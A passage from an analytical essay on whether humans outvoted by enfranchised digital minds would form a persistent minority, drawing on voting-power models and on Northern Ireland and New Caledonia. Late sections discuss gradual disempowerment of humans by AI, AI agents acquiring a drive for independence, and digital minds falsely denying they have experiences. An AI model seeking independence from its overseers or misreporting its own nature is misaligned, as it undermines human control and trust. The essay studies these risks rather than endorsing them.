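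Ingham and Kolodny doubt that this definition is adequate if the complaint concerns power. They imagine a million voters who always follow the Bolshevik party's leaders and 2,000,001 who always vote the opposite way. If the leaders had told their followers to vote no instead of yes, the others would all have voted yes, and the followers would still have lost. Abizadeh finds the same pattern among racial minorities, but here it arises without any difference of race, language or region.

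The other complaints, except for Jones's, separate the two kinds of group better. Jones's principle that everyone is due a share of satisfied preferences implies that Bolsheviks are due theirs. This is a serious objection, at least if the principle covers every preference that people express by voting. The remaining complaints depend on facts beyond being outvoted. A majority would wrong Bolsheviks if it imprisoned them, and would make them inferiors if it treated them as vermin, but outvoting them does neither.

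The difference is better explained by what each group loses votes on than by whether its members could choose to change. A Bolshevik's defeats usually concern how everyone should live, while his daily needs are much like his neighbours'. He wants clean water and a reliable bus, and other people vote for those things for their own reasons. In the divided town, he might lose the vote on nationalising the bakery and win the one on the school roof. The thirty lose votes on things they need for themselves, which nobody else happens to need. Choice is a weaker explanation because, although a Bolshevik can change his mind while a member of a linguistic minority cannot change her mother tongue, people do not simply choose what to believe. Few would say that a religious minority has no complaint because its members could convert.

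By this test, humans under a digital majority would mostly resemble the thirty. Humans need clean air, food, sleep and time to think, and digital minds need none of these in the same form. A human might join the majority by becoming an emulation, if that were possible, but that would be far more demanding than learning a new language. On some questions, though, humans would be more like the Bolsheviks. If they voted every year to make digital minds their property again and lost every time, they would have deservedly lost an argument about justice, and nobody would owe them a victory on another question to make up for it.

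### A century of comfortable defeats

Suppose the country with a million human voters and a billion digital ones holds 20 votes a year for a century, and humans lose all 2,000. They vote to keep the Moon free of data centres, to slow down parliamentary debate and to keep the old calendar, and each time the digital majority votes the other way. But the majority leaves humans safe, rich and free to speak, worship, marry and work as they please.

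Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing resources between humans and "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that get far more well-being than humans do from the same resources. Humans could receive everything, nothing, or 0.01 percent. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that 0.01 percent might be nearly as good for humans as everything, in which case humans could be very rich. Someone who wanted only to maximise total well-being would prefer that humans receive nothing, but would consider giving them 0.01 percent about 99.99 percent as good. Since both sides do so well under this division, Shulman and Bostrom think it makes sense to aim for it in advance, partly as insurance against being wrong about morality.

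The estimate for humans depends on an enormous increase in wealth. If total wealth grew 10,000-fold, 0.01 percent of it would equal everything that exists today. If it grew a million-fold, the same share would be 100 times today's total. Past some point more wealth adds little to a human life, so this small share could be nearly as good for humans as the whole. But the comparison covers only resources and leaves out the value of having a say in decisions such as what happens to the Moon.

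In this century the complaint about harmful policies doesn't apply, because the example rules them out. Most of the reason for Christiano's minimum outcome standard also disappears if the standard measures how well people live. Jones's complaint still applies, since humans have won none of 2,000 votes, but it is weaker. Humans already have most of what they want for their own lives, and each victory for them would disappoint about a thousand digital voters for every human it pleased. Greenaway's complaint is as strong as before, because humans have lived for a hundred years under laws they voted against and have no prospect of anything else.

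Whether humans are inferiors depends on the attitude with which the majority looks after them. Shulman and Bostrom compare protecting humans to the common practice of supporting minorities with expensive needs, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. White rhinos and the Royal Family both receive costly public support, but only the Royal Family is also shown deference and asked for its views. A digital majority could provide for humans equally well while treating them as inferiors, as superiors, or as equals with unusual needs. Good treatment answers Kolodny's complaint only if it includes treating humans as people whose opinions are worth hearing.

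Pettit's complaint is the hardest to answer with good treatment. So far, saying that the majority leaves humans free has meant only that it does not interfere with them. If it could take away their wealth next year by an ordinary vote, they are in the position of the lucky slave, even after a hundred good years. They would be free in Pettit's sense only if something other than the majority's goodwill kept it from interfering, such as a constitution it could not amend alone and courts it did not control.

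### Has anything important been lost?

One could reasonably answer that very little has gone wrong. Most people care more about their health, families and work than about the calendar, and in this century all of those go well. Individual humans also gave up little control. Even if only the million humans could vote, and everyone voted at random, one person's vote would decide something about once every 63 years, and less often in real elections. Many people also live contentedly for decades in foreign countries where they cannot vote.

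Human rule might have been much worse. A century of it could have included wars and poverty that the digital majority prevented, and it would be strange to accept those to keep the old calendar. The majority may also have been right on many of the 2,000 questions. On Waldron's view, if the majority took human interests properly into account, no one is less safe or less free because human opinions lost.

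Most humans would probably mind losing the vote altogether, even though every result would stay the same. This is an obvious challenge to the view that constant defeat does little harm, but someone who holds that view can explain it. Taking away the vote would publicly mark humans as inferiors and remove a possible protection if the majority ever divided, while losing 2,000 times does neither.

This answer is persuasive about comfort and individual influence. It is weaker about the future because it relies on hindsight, and the people living through the century could not know that it would go well. In the fortieth year, a woman deciding whether to have children would have to guess whether the next generation of digital voters would be as generous as this one. If that worry is the main thing left, she needs a secure guarantee, which winning a few votes about the calendar would not provide.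 Someone who shares Greenaway's concern will still want more than a guarantee, since a person can be completely secure in a country she has had no part in shaping.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest providing security by creating a supermajority of digital minds that want to preserve the settlement and will design their successors to want the same. This would challenge Pettit's argument about virtuous rulers. Pettit admits that his argument would lose force against rulers who could not lose their virtue. He dismisses such rulers as fantasy because no human being is like that, but a digital mind might be.

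But Pettit has a second argument, made against letting a robot without a will of its own run the state. Unless people can later question and change the arrangement, future generations will live under the will of whoever set it up. Digital voters with fixed loyalties would raise the same problem for humans born after them. The digital voters might also object that they live under someone else's will, since humans would be safe only because their ancestors had decided in advance how a billion other citizens would vote. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it is wrong to engineer someone's preferences so that she will consent, and note that people would be uneasy about doing this to children through their genes.

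## When would humans actually lose every vote?

The imaginary century of 2,000 defeats rests on the assumption that humans would always lose. The mixed town shows that being outnumbered would not be enough to cause this. If the 70 there voted by tossing coins, the 30 would win almost every time.

### Two thousand against a million

Lionel Penrose, whose measure of voting power dates from 1946, worked out how much a small united group can control. A catalogue entry for his papers, Wellcome Collection's *Graph and Tabulated Data* (1946), lists a table he prepared for an essay called "The Control of Groups by Resolute Minorities". The table shows the percentages of decisions that "resolute blocs" control.

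Suppose that 2,000 humans always vote together and that 1,000,000 digital minds each vote by tossing a coin. The digital votes will split almost evenly, and the standard deviation of the margin between the two sides is the square root of the number of coins, here 1,000 votes. Humans lose only if the digital votes go against them by more than 2,000, or two standard deviations, so they win about 97.7 percent of the time.

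In general, a bloc of h voters facing N others who vote independently and at random wins with probability Φ(h/√N), where Φ is the distribution function of the normal (bell-shaped) curve. With 1,000 humans instead of 2,000, the chance would be Φ(1), or about 84 percent. Because the probability depends on the square root of N, humans facing a hundred times as many digital minds would need only ten times as many voters to keep the same chance.

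In the country with a million humans and more than a billion digital minds, humans could decide the vote without all agreeing. If the digital minds voted by coin toss, one side would typically lead among them by about 32,000 votes. If humans split 55 to 45, the larger human side would lead by 100,000 votes among humans and would win 99.9 percent of the time.

### Votes that move together

As the House results showed, real elections are seldom as close as they would be if every voter tossed a coin. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) tested the coin-tossing assumption on American and European elections in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*. They found that a single vote was about a hundredth as likely to be decisive in an electorate 100 times as large, rather than a tenth as likely, as the assumption predicts.

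They also mention a slightly more realistic assumption, in which each voter supports one side with probability p, and p varies from one election to the next. The value of p might average 50 percent, for example, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. They think even this is too simple, but it removes almost all of the humans' advantage. The typical lead among a million digital voters becomes about 100,000 instead of 1,000, and the 2,000 humans win only 50.8 percent of the time.

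Digital voters might also deliberately vote together. In Gelman's *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, people who agree to do this increase their own power but reduce the average power of the whole electorate. Under a simple model, the best size for a bloc is about 1.4 times the square root of the number of voters, or 1,400 in an electorate of a million. If the million digital voters formed 500 blocs of 2,000, and each bloc decided its vote with a single coin toss, the humans' chance of winning would fall from 97.7 percent to 51.8 percent.

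In both cases humans still win half the time, because digital opinion is as likely to swing towards them as away from them. Humans become a persistent minority only if digital opinion leans against them on nearly every question.

### How many digital votes would humans need?

In a simple model, all humans vote the same way, there are k digital voters for every human, and a share q of the digital voters sides with the humans. For each human, the human side has 1 + qk votes out of 1 + k. It needs more than half to win, so q must be greater than (1 − 1/k)/2. If only 70 percent of humans are on one side, that side needs more digital support to win.

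| Digital voters per human | Digital support needed if all humans agree | Digital support needed by a human majority of 70 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | over 25% | over 40% |
| 5 | over 40% | over 46% |
| 10 | over 45% | over 48% |
| 100 | over 49.5% | over 49.8% |
| 1,000 | over 49.95% | over 49.98% |

If digital support for the human side never rises above 40 percent, humans lose every vote, whether digital voters outnumber them ten to one or a hundred to one. Growth beyond ten to one barely changes the digital support humans need to win, which never exceeds half, but it greatly reduces how often their own votes matter. At ten to one, united humans decide the result whenever between 45 and 55 percent of digital voters agree with them. At a thousand to one, they decide it only when that share is between 49.95 and 50.05 percent.

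The result also depends on how much digital support varies from one question to the next. If digital voters outnumber humans a hundred to one and exactly 40 percent of them side with humans every time, humans never win. If that share averages 40 percent but is equally likely to fall anywhere between 20 and 60 percent, humans win about one vote in four.

If the digital voters are copies that always agree with one another, q is either zero or 100 percent in any single vote. Humans are then never decisive, and they win only when the copies agree with them.

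When there are several families of copies, the number of families matters more than the number of copies. If three equal families far outnumber the humans, at least two of them are always on the same side, so humans never decide a vote. If four equal families choose independently and at random, they split two against two in three out of eight votes on average, and humans decide those votes if they vote together.

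These figures are only illustrative, because no digital mind has ever voted and nobody knows what q would be. It could also be very different for a vote on a tax than for a vote on a data centre on the Moon.

### Why losers usually win something else

James Madison's *The Federalist 10* (1787) gives a reason to expect variation. Madison worried about factions, which he defined as groups that share a passion or interest opposed to other people's rights or the good of the community. A minority faction will be outvoted, but a majority faction can use elections to get what it wants, and he did not trust morality or religion to stop it.

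Madison's remedy was to "extend the sphere": a larger country would contain a greater variety of parties and interests, so a majority would be less likely to share a motive for violating other people's rights. If a majority did share one, its members would find it harder to discover their own strength and act together.

Political scientists call interests cross-cutting when people divide into different groups on different issues. Ten, discussing Christiano, explains that people who lose on one issue can then join with a different group to form a majority on another.

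The political scientist Nicholas Miller (1983), in *Pluralism and Social Choice*, connected this idea with a puzzle in the mathematics of voting. When interests are cross-cutting, it may be possible to persuade a majority to replace any policy with another. Voting theorists had tended to see this as a defect. Miller argued that it may help keep a democracy stable, and he later explained that it gives current losers a reason to keep taking part.

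*Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice* (Miller, 1992) gives an example that could easily arise in the mixed town. Three equal groups of voters are considering a bypass and Sunday shopping. The first wants both, the second wants Sunday shopping but opposes the bypass, and the third wants the reverse. If the town votes on each question separately, both proposals pass by two to one. But if the second and third groups each care more about blocking the proposal they oppose than about passing the one they want, they can agree to vote down both. Miller calls this a coalition of minorities. The first group can break it up by offering the third a bypass without Sunday shopping, but that deal can be challenged too, so no group's defeat has to be final.

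Cross-cutting interests also spread victories more evenly. If 60 percent of voters favour the winning side on each of two issues, and opinions on the two are unrelated, 36 percent of people win on both, 48 percent win on one and 16 percent win on neither. If the same people form the majority both times, 60 percent win on both and 40 percent win on neither. The average person wins 60 percent of the time in either case. Over 20 such issues, about one person in 91 million would lose every time if opinions were unrelated, compared with 40 percent of people if the majority were always the same.

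### When cross-cutting interests fail

Coalitions of minorities are impossible when more than half the voters are on the winning side of every issue, as the seventy are in the divided town. Miller shows that even without such a majority, people who win on one issue and lose on another will not overturn both results unless most of them care more about the issue they lose. In the example with 60 percent majorities and unrelated opinions, about 71 percent of them would have to feel that way.

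Ten describes two ways a society can lose its cross-cutting interests. Most people may have one interest that overrides all their others, or their main interests may be joined in a "seamless web" that separates them from people with different interests. Religion, ethnicity and economic position sometimes combine this way, so that a vote on a school roof is also a vote on which community should receive public money.

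A persistent minority can exist even when no group always wins, so humans could lose every vote to a digital majority that is itself quite divided. In a scaled-up version of one of Miller's examples, three digital factions of two million voters each and a million humans vote on copying, electricity and the Moon. On each question, a different pair of factions outvotes the third faction and the humans by four million to three million. Each faction wins two of the three votes, but the humans lose all of them.

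Humans might gain if the factions traded votes. Suppose one faction lost the vote on the Moon and cares more about that than about electricity, while another lost the vote on electricity and cares more about that than about the Moon. They can trade votes and reverse both results. Humans, who were on the losing side both times, would then get their way on both issues. This would be partly luck, since the two factions have a majority between them and do not need human votes.

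### What would unite digital minds against humans?

Madison thought the most common and lasting source of faction was the unequal distribution of property. If a country gave digital minds the vote but nothing else, humans would at first own almost all the property. A tax on inherited wealth would then take from humans and benefit digital minds. Madison observed that every shilling of tax a majority imposes on a minority is "a shilling saved to their own pockets". Property seems the most likely source of a lasting split because many other disputes, such as those over land and public payments, would divide voters the same way.

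Differences in thinking speed could also divide the two groups. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, point out that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property happened as often as usual, but on a digital timescale, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them. If digital minds thought a thousand times faster than people, an upheaval once every hundred years of their experience would happen roughly every five weeks of calendar time. A person who lived to 80 would see some 800. Humans would therefore have a strong interest in rules that are very hard to change, while digital citizens might feel they had waited a lifetime for a reform that humans considered hasty.

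The two groups would also need different legal protections. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that many human rights make no sense for digital people, and vice versa. Because someone can bring a digital person back from a saved copy, the paper also suggests a possible right to leave certain conditions permanently, with a ban on reloading copies that had objected to being reloaded. Few humans would have a personal reason to oppose that right, unless they owned the copies. Groups with different needs can often help each other by giving way on questions that matter mainly to the other. But if digital minds outnumbered humans a thousand to one, they would seldom need to trade for human votes.

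Copying would weaken Madison's remedy, because a billion copies enlarge the electorate without adding variety. Madison considered preventing factions by giving every citizen the same opinions and interests, but dismissed this as impracticable. It might be easy with digital minds. Bostrom and Shulman observe that copying an AI whose goals do not refer to itself produces a population with identical motives. A thousand copies that all want a certain forest to survive have nothing to quarrel about, though they might quarrel a great deal if each wanted to own a house there. Copies with identical motives could also coordinate without much communication, since each could guess what the others would do by asking what it would do itself.

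Bostrom and Shulman suggest preferring to create minds whose wishes, taken together, do not conflict strongly with those of the existing population, especially if the new minds will be powerful. In the model, this would raise q before anyone voted.

### What would divide digital minds from one another?

Digital minds might be more loyal to particular people than to one another. Bostrom and Shulman expect that engineers will eventually be able to build agents that closely share the aims of a particular person or organisation. Suppose 600 million digital voters always voted with the owners of one company and 400 million with the owners of another. The first company's owners would win every time they disagreed with the second's. The losers would include 400 million digital minds as well as most humans, so the conflict would not simply be between humans and digital minds.

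Bostrom and Shulman also worry that people and digital minds might come under pressure to become extremely loyal to a faction, altering their own motives if necessary. Such loyalty, whether in humans or digital minds, would make cross-cutting alliances much harder.

Emulations would start with the opinions of the people they were copied from. If emulators copied everyone in the country equally often, the digital vote would at first divide exactly as the human vote did, and most humans would win most of the time. If a billion emulations all came from a few hundred unusually productive people, those people's opinions would count for far more than anyone else's. Either way, the emulations might stop thinking like humans, because emulations that ran much faster than people would soon have far more experience, and they would no longer need food or sleep.

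Much would also depend on what digital minds wanted for themselves. Some might be content to serve, and would not mind having an owner or being switched off. Others might seek self-determination, wanting to own themselves, choose their work and take part in politics. Developers might create the second kind on purpose, for instance because customers found a companion with no wishes of its own unconvincing, or wanted a likeness of a dead relative with the relative's whole personality. They might also create it by accident, if a desire for independence helped an AI agent achieve its goals. Minds that began as willing servants might also change as they reflected or as people copied and adjusted them.

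Willing servants would have little reason to campaign for the vote, so the digital minds that obtained it might be mainly those that had demanded it, many of them perhaps against their human owners' wishes. If so, digital voters would be less sympathetic to humans on questions of property than digital minds in general would be. But the first generation would include companions and likenesses of relatives, which might have strong ties to the people they lived with.

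Free digital workers might also come into conflict with willing servants. A company that could create any number of servants would not need to pay a free worker much. Free workers might therefore want to ban new servants, while humans who lived on the servants' earnings would oppose the ban. Wealth could divide digital minds too. Competition from copies might keep most of them poor, while a few that had scarce hardware or a valuable skill became very rich. Poor humans and poor digital minds might then vote together for higher taxes, which would weaken the original division over property.

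Some digital minds might have no political opinions. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes an imaginary AI called Emma, whose mind works much like a human adult's and who would therefore have similar interests in taking part in politics. Her developer does not let her form or express political views, to avoid angering users. If a country gave a million Emmas the vote, they might not vote, in which case humans would still cast most of the votes. If they began to form opinions, they might well agree that nobody should treat them that way again, but they would not necessarily agree about other issues, such as taxes.

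### Human allies and human disagreements

Some humans would side with digital minds. Caviola and Saad's median respondent expected 30 percent of citizens to favour civil rights for digital minds, and saw a 37.5 percent chance that these rights would become one of the five most contentious issues in American politics. If digital minds later gained the vote and human opinion stayed the same, that 30 percent would usually be on the winning side of votes about those rights. Some digital minds might also side with the humans who opposed them. The median respondent expected 11.5 percent of digital minds to claim, systematically and falsely, that they had no experiences, and these minds might not support a campaign based on the claim that they did.

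Humans also disagree with one another about most questions unrelated to digital minds. Suppose the billion digital voters always vote as a bloc, and so decide every result, and that half of the million humans agree with them on each of 20 questions. If each human's opinions on the different questions are unrelated, only about one human will lose all 20 votes. If nine humans in ten oppose the digital side each time, about 122,000 will lose all 20, and if 99 in 100 do, about 818,000 will. Humans have equally little influence over the results in all these cases, but they form a large persistent minority only if they mostly agree with one another.

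## What has happened to real groups that kept losing?

Several groups have been outvoted by the same majority for decades. Their experience is the closest available evidence on how humans would fare under a digital majority. This evidence is imperfect because most of these groups also suffered discrimination or violence, and it is hard to separate those effects from the effects of being outvoted.

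### Counting defeats in the United States

In *Who Loses in American Democracy?*, Hajnal (2009) used national exit polls and a sample of mayoral elections to work out how many voters in each demographic group had backed a losing candidate in each election. Good Authority's *African American Voters as Superlosers* (2009) summarises his figures for "superlosers", people who in a single year voted for the losing candidates for president, Congress and governor. Superlosers made up 41 percent of Black voters, compared with 14 percent of Asian American, 9 percent of white and 4 percent of Latino voters. By comparison, a voter with an even chance in each of three independent contests would lose all three 12.5 percent of the time.

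Part of the explanation is that most Black voters are Democrats, and 24 percent of all Democrats were superlosers. But a wide gap remained after Hajnal controlled for party, ideology, income and other differences. He blamed much the same things as Guinier: winner-take-all elections, Black voters who vote alike, and white voters who mostly vote the other way. Black voters did best in elections to the House of Representatives, which he attributed to how states had drawn the districts.

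Even so, 59 percent of Black voters backed at least one winner. The count covers one year at a time, so it cannot show whether the same people lost year after year. Losing an election also matters less to voters if the winner does what they wanted.

Hajnal later examined that last possibility by comparing Americans' policy preferences with federal spending over four decades. Clark, writing for the University of California, reports that Black voters were 5 percent more likely than white voters to have their preferences ignored. That gap was larger than any other Hajnal examined, including those between rich and poor and between men and women, but far smaller than the gap in lost elections. A likely reason is that Black and white Americans often want the same things from the government, so a Black voter whose candidates all lost may still get the highway she wanted. An average over many policies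 can also hide constant defeats on the few questions that matter most to a group.

### What losing does to people's trust

Most voters on the losing side of an election accept the result, but they like the system less than the winners do. In *Losers' Consent* (2005), Christopher Anderson and four colleagues used surveys from many democracies to compare people who had voted for losing parties with people who had voted for winning ones. The losers were less satisfied with how democracy worked and trusted government less, and their discontent grew if they lost again at the next election. Luigi Curini, Willy Jou and Vincenzo Memoli (2012) also found that satisfaction depended on past results as well as the latest one.

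How much losing hurts depends on how much power the winners get. In 1997 Anderson and Christine Guillory compared 11 European countries and found that losers were more satisfied with democracy where parties usually shared power than where the winner governed alone. Winners were a little less satisfied where parties shared it.

These studies provide little evidence about people who never win. Most of the losers supported parties that had governed before or could expect to govern again, and losing twice in a row is common. A survey answer about satisfaction also doesn't show whether someone will stop paying taxes.

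Drutman (2021), in *Elections, Political Parties, and Multiracial, Multiethnic Democracy*, goes further, claiming that democracy lasts only if the losers believe no loss is permanent. People who are convinced they can never win again may turn to violence, and he gives the American Civil War as an example. But the white South was not a persistent minority. Its politicians had been powerful in Washington for decades, and seven states left the Union after losing one presidential election, before Abraham Lincoln took office. White Southerners feared they would keep losing from then on, above all on slavery. So the expectation of defeat can be enough to start a war, and the people who fear defeat may be in the wrong.

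### Exclusion from office and rebellion

Lars-Erik Cederman, Andreas Wimmer and Brian Min tested the link with violence on a much larger scale in *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?* (2010). They asked experts to classify how much access each politically important ethnic group in 155 countries had to executive power, year by year from 1946 to 2005. Some groups ruled alone, some were junior partners in a government, and others had no power or faced active discrimination. Groups excluded from central government were more likely to rebel, especially if they were large, had fought the government before or had recently lost power.

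In *Predicting the Decline of Ethnic Civil War* (2017), Cederman, Kristian Gleditsch and Julian Wucherpfennig later linked a fall in ethnic civil wars since the mid-1990s to governments that had given more groups rights, autonomy or a share of power. Causation could partly run the other way in both studies, since a government may exclude a group because it already expects trouble from it.

Being excluded from office is also different from losing votes. Many of the excluded groups lived under dictators and had no meaningful vote. A group can also lose an election and still get ministers, if the rules give every large party a place in government. The research is therefore better evidence about the dangers of excluding groups from office than of outvoting them.

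The finding about groups that had recently lost power is worrying for the digital case. If a country gave the vote to digital minds that already outnumbered its people, humans would at once lose control over government, which they had never had to share. The finding suggests they would be among the groups most likely to rebel, at least if they thought they could win.

### Northern Ireland, 1921 to 1972

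Few democracies have resembled the divided town as closely as Northern Ireland. About two-thirds of its people were Protestants, most of them unionists who wanted to stay in the United Kingdom. The other third were Catholics, most of them nationalists who wanted a united Ireland. The Ulster Unionist Party won all 12 elections to the regional parliament between 1921 and 1969 and never held fewer than 32 of the 52 seats. In half a century, nationalists passed only one bill of their own, the Wild Birds Protection Act of 1931. No Catholic joined the cabinet until 1971.

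At first the region elected its parliament by proportional representation, which gives parties seats roughly in line with their votes. The government abolished this in 1929. As a result, Nationalists lost only one of their 12 seats, while the Labour Party lost two of its three. The prime minister, James Craig, had said he wanted members who were either for the union or against it. Protestant and Catholic workers shared an interest in wages and rents, and the new rule made it harder for a party based on that interest to survive. In Miller's terms, the government had deliberately weakened a cross-cutting interest.

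Catholics also lost some elections in which they were the majority. The Cameron Commission, which the regional government appointed to investigate the disorder of 1968, reported that the city of Londonderry had 14,429 Catholic voters and 8,781 others, but unionists held 12 of the 20 council seats. The boundaries put 10,047 of the Catholics into one ward with eight seats. Unionists won all 12 seats in the other two wards, where Catholics made up at least a third of the voters. Many lodgers and adult children living at home had no vote in local elections. Councils allocated public housing and hired staff, so control of a council affected who got a home or a job.

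The civil rights marches of 1968 were mainly about this unfairness. The marchers wanted equal votes in local elections, fair electoral boundaries, fair allocation of housing and an end to emergency police powers. The unionist majority could have granted all of this and still won every vote in parliament. This suggests people marched more because of discrimination than because their side kept losing. But constant defeat helps explain why the discrimination lasted so long. The region's founding statute banned laws that discriminated by religion, but the ban did little, partly because no government ever needed Catholic votes.

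On 5 October 1968, police with batons attacked a march in Londonderry in front of television cameras. Within two months, under pressure from London, the regional government promised reforms, but they came too late to stop the violence. British troops arrived in August 1969, and in August 1971 the government began imprisoning suspects without trial. In January 1972 soldiers shot dead 13 unarmed people at another march in the city, and two months later London suspended the regional parliament. The conflict killed about 3,500 people over three decades.

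### New Caledonia: keeping newcomers off the roll

New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, has about 270,000 inhabitants. Roughly 41 percent are Kanaks, the indigenous people, and 24 percent are of European origin, as Craymer reported for Reuters in June 2026. Immigration made the Kanaks a minority, as French officials had wanted. In 1972 the French prime minister, Pierre Messmer, wrote that only a majority from outside the Pacific would prevent indigenous nationalism in the long run.

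After deadly fighting in New Caledonia in the 1980s, France and the two sides negotiated a settlement that included an unusual limit on voting. Under the Nouméa Accord of 1998 and a law of 1999, French citizens had to live in the territory for ten years before they could vote for its Congress. The aim was to stop recent arrivals from outvoting people with lasting ties there.

Bruno Py, a law lecturer, moved to Nouméa in 1995 and could not register for the 1999 election. He took France to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. In *Case of Py v. France* (2005), the judges first found that the Congress was a legislature, so the right to free elections applied to it. They accepted that a residence rule could have a legitimate aim. But they wrote that this rule "might appear disproportionate", because ten years equalled two full terms of the Congress and Py had to obey its laws in the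 meantime, including criminal laws with penalties of up to ten years in prison. In an earlier case from a region of northern Italy, the residence requirement had been four years.

The rule survived because a clause allows for "local requirements" in overseas territories. The judges ruled unanimously for France, finding that the restriction had helped to end a bloody conflict and belonged to a transitional phase on the way to self-determination. They also relied on the United Nations Human Rights Committee, which had approved similar restrictions in 2002. That approval covered only votes on self-determination, however, and Py wanted to vote for an ordinary legislature.

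The transition then lasted many years. In 2007 France froze the roll, so that people who had arrived after 1998 could not qualify however long they stayed. At the time of Py's case, the government said 7.5 percent of voters were excluded. By 2026, according to Devpolicy's *After Bougival* (2026), the roll left out an estimated 37,492 French citizens. A group of excluded residents complained to the French Constitutional Council that they paid taxes without a vote (RNZ, 2025), but the Council upheld the restrictions in September 2025.

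Limiting the franchise did not give the Kanaks a majority. Independence lost referendums in 2018 and 2020, with 43 and then 47 percent of the vote. France refused to postpone a third, held in December 2021 during a Covid outbreak and a period of Kanak mourning, and independence supporters boycotted it.

### The unrest of 2024 and what followed

In 2024 President Macron's government tried to amend the constitution to open New Caledonia's electoral roll to more voters. Critics said the change would give the vote to tens of thousands of immigrants from France. Violence broke out on 13 May. Both communities built barricades, and parts of the capital became no-go zones (ABC News' *Macron suspends controversial voting reform in New Caledonia*). The unrest caused 14 deaths, more than two billion euros of damage and a 13.5 percent fall in output, according to Asia Pacific Report's *Two years after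 New Caledonia's violent uprising, tensions remain high*. Macron suspended the reform in June, and a new prime minister, Michel Barnier, dropped it in October (BenarNews' *French PM scraps divisive New Caledonia electoral change after months of unrest*).

The Kanaks had grievances besides voting rights. CIVICUS Lens' *New Caledonia* reports that about a third of Kanaks live in poverty, compared with 9 percent of other residents, and that 8 percent have a university degree, compared with 54 percent of people with European connections. But the immediate trigger was a pending change to the electorate. Kanaks who already lost on independence expected the change to make them lose by more, and on more questions.

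In July 2025 negotiators at Bougival, near Paris, drafted a compromise. It would have created a "State of New Caledonia" within France, with its own nationality, and given more seats in Congress to the Southern Province, where most loyalists (supporters of remaining French) live. The main independence coalition, the FLNKS, rejected it on 13 August. The French Senate passed a revised version in February 2026, but on 2 April the National Assembly voted 190 to 107 for a motion to reject it, proposed by Emmanuel Tjibaou, a Kanak deputy. The motion passed because parties of the French left and far right both disliked the bill.

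In May the French parliament made a smaller change, adding people born in the territory to the electoral roll. This added 10,519 voters, according to Les Nouvelles Calédoniennes' *Provinciales* (2026), so roughly 27,000 people were still excluded. At the election on 28 June, independence parties won 26 of the 54 seats, loyalists won 24, and Eveil Océanien, a small party with roots among Polynesian islanders, won four. Lowy Institute (2026) concluded that the larger roll had made little difference.

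Holding the most seats did not help the independence side much. Eveil Océanien made a pact with the loyalists, and together they took both the presidency and the vice-presidency of the government, which loyalists and independence supporters had usually divided (RANE, 2026). Independence supporters still got five of the 11 ministers, because the rules allocate posts in proportion to seats. In August the FLNKS refused to join a delegation to Paris, complaining among other things that it had been sidelined from the institutions (Les Nouvelles Calédoniennes, *Pourquoi le FLNKS n’ira pas à Paris*, 2026).

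In late November 2026 the French overseas minister said she would respect the local parties' choice not to resume talks before the presidential term ends in 2027, but that this did not mean leaving everything as it was (Les Nouvelles Calédoniennes, *Avenir institutionnel*, 2026).

The Kanaks are a doubtful example of a persistent minority. They have lost every vote on independence, but Louis Mapou, a pro-independence politician, became president of New Caledonia's government in 2021, and four seats decided who governed in 2026. Without the restricted electoral roll, they would probably have lost more often, though nobody can say how much more often.

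New Caledonia is the closest precedent for protecting established residents from being outvoted by newcomers, but such a rule would be much harder to sustain with digital minds. In the earlier example of a million humans and 1,000 digital minds that double in number every year, a ten-year wait for the vote would only delay the digital majority from the tenth year to the twentieth. A rule that admitted everyone born locally would also admit every copy made in the country. Freezing the electoral roll would keep new minds out permanently, but the Strasbourg judges accepted a much milder rule, and only as a temporary measure.

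### Did these groups need elections?

Groups that kept losing votes won much of what they got by other means. Civil rights marchers in Northern Ireland won fairer local elections, and the unrest in New Caledonia stopped a constitutional amendment. A group can also withhold its labor, go to court, find allies elsewhere, govern its own territory or threaten to leave. Most of these methods work because the majority needs something from the minority, or because someone stronger than the majority can intervene.

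Labour is the clearest example. In May 1974 Protestant workers in Northern Ireland went on strike against a new government in which unionists and nationalists shared power. They controlled the power stations, which the army could not run without them, and the government collapsed after two weeks. These strikers belonged to the larger community, but a minority with the same jobs could have done the same.

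Humans would lose this kind of influence if digital minds did nearly all the work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this influence matters even when nobody strikes. People deliberately steer governments and companies by voting or choosing what to buy, but these institutions also have to look after people because they depend on human work. Wages have made up about 60 percent of American national income for over a century. If AI took over that work, employers could ignore unions, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues think humans could lose control this way without any machine seizing power.

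In their account, which was not about digital voters, humans could keep all the votes and still lose influence. Pensioners are a partial counterexample. They do little paid work, but they vote in large numbers, so politicians are careful with their pensions. Humans under a digital majority would not have that protection, because nobody would need their work and they would have too few votes to make up for that.

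Outvoted humans might still own property. If they began with nearly all of it, they could refuse to lease land or sell electricity, and digital minds would have to bargain with them. But the digital majority could change the laws that protect ownership.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He points out that the paper's feedback loops all make matters worse, whereas people who see a threat coming usually organise against it, and others organise against them. He suggests that the expectation of very advanced AI might cause the largest upheaval, before the technology arrives.

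The real cases support him on this. Kanaks rioted over voters who had not yet joined the roll, and Southern states seceded before Lincoln had done anything to them. Humans who still did most of the work and held most of the votes would probably fight a plan to enfranchise digital minds in large numbers, and might block it or win guarantees in exchange. Kulveit and colleagues consider such resistance, but argue that companies profiting from AI would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Neither side can settle the question from history, since opposition sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. But it would be most effective early, while employers and governments still needed people, and less effective once humans had lost several elections.

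### Protest when machines do the policing

Protest can work by causing disruption. The 2024 unrest in New Caledonia cost France billions of euros, and two years later France had some 2,400 security personnel there to keep an election peaceful. Humans could still block roads or cut cables under a digital majority, but a government with machine police could deploy far more officers than France did, for much less money.

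Human police and soldiers also sometimes refuse orders, especially orders to shoot people like themselves, so a ruler who depends on them has to consider what they will tolerate. Obedient machines would remove that limit. Digital minds with opinions of their own might not, since a mind that can vote can presumably also have a conscience. Humans would be safer facing digital police who could refuse orders than if tools that could not refuse enforced both sides' laws.

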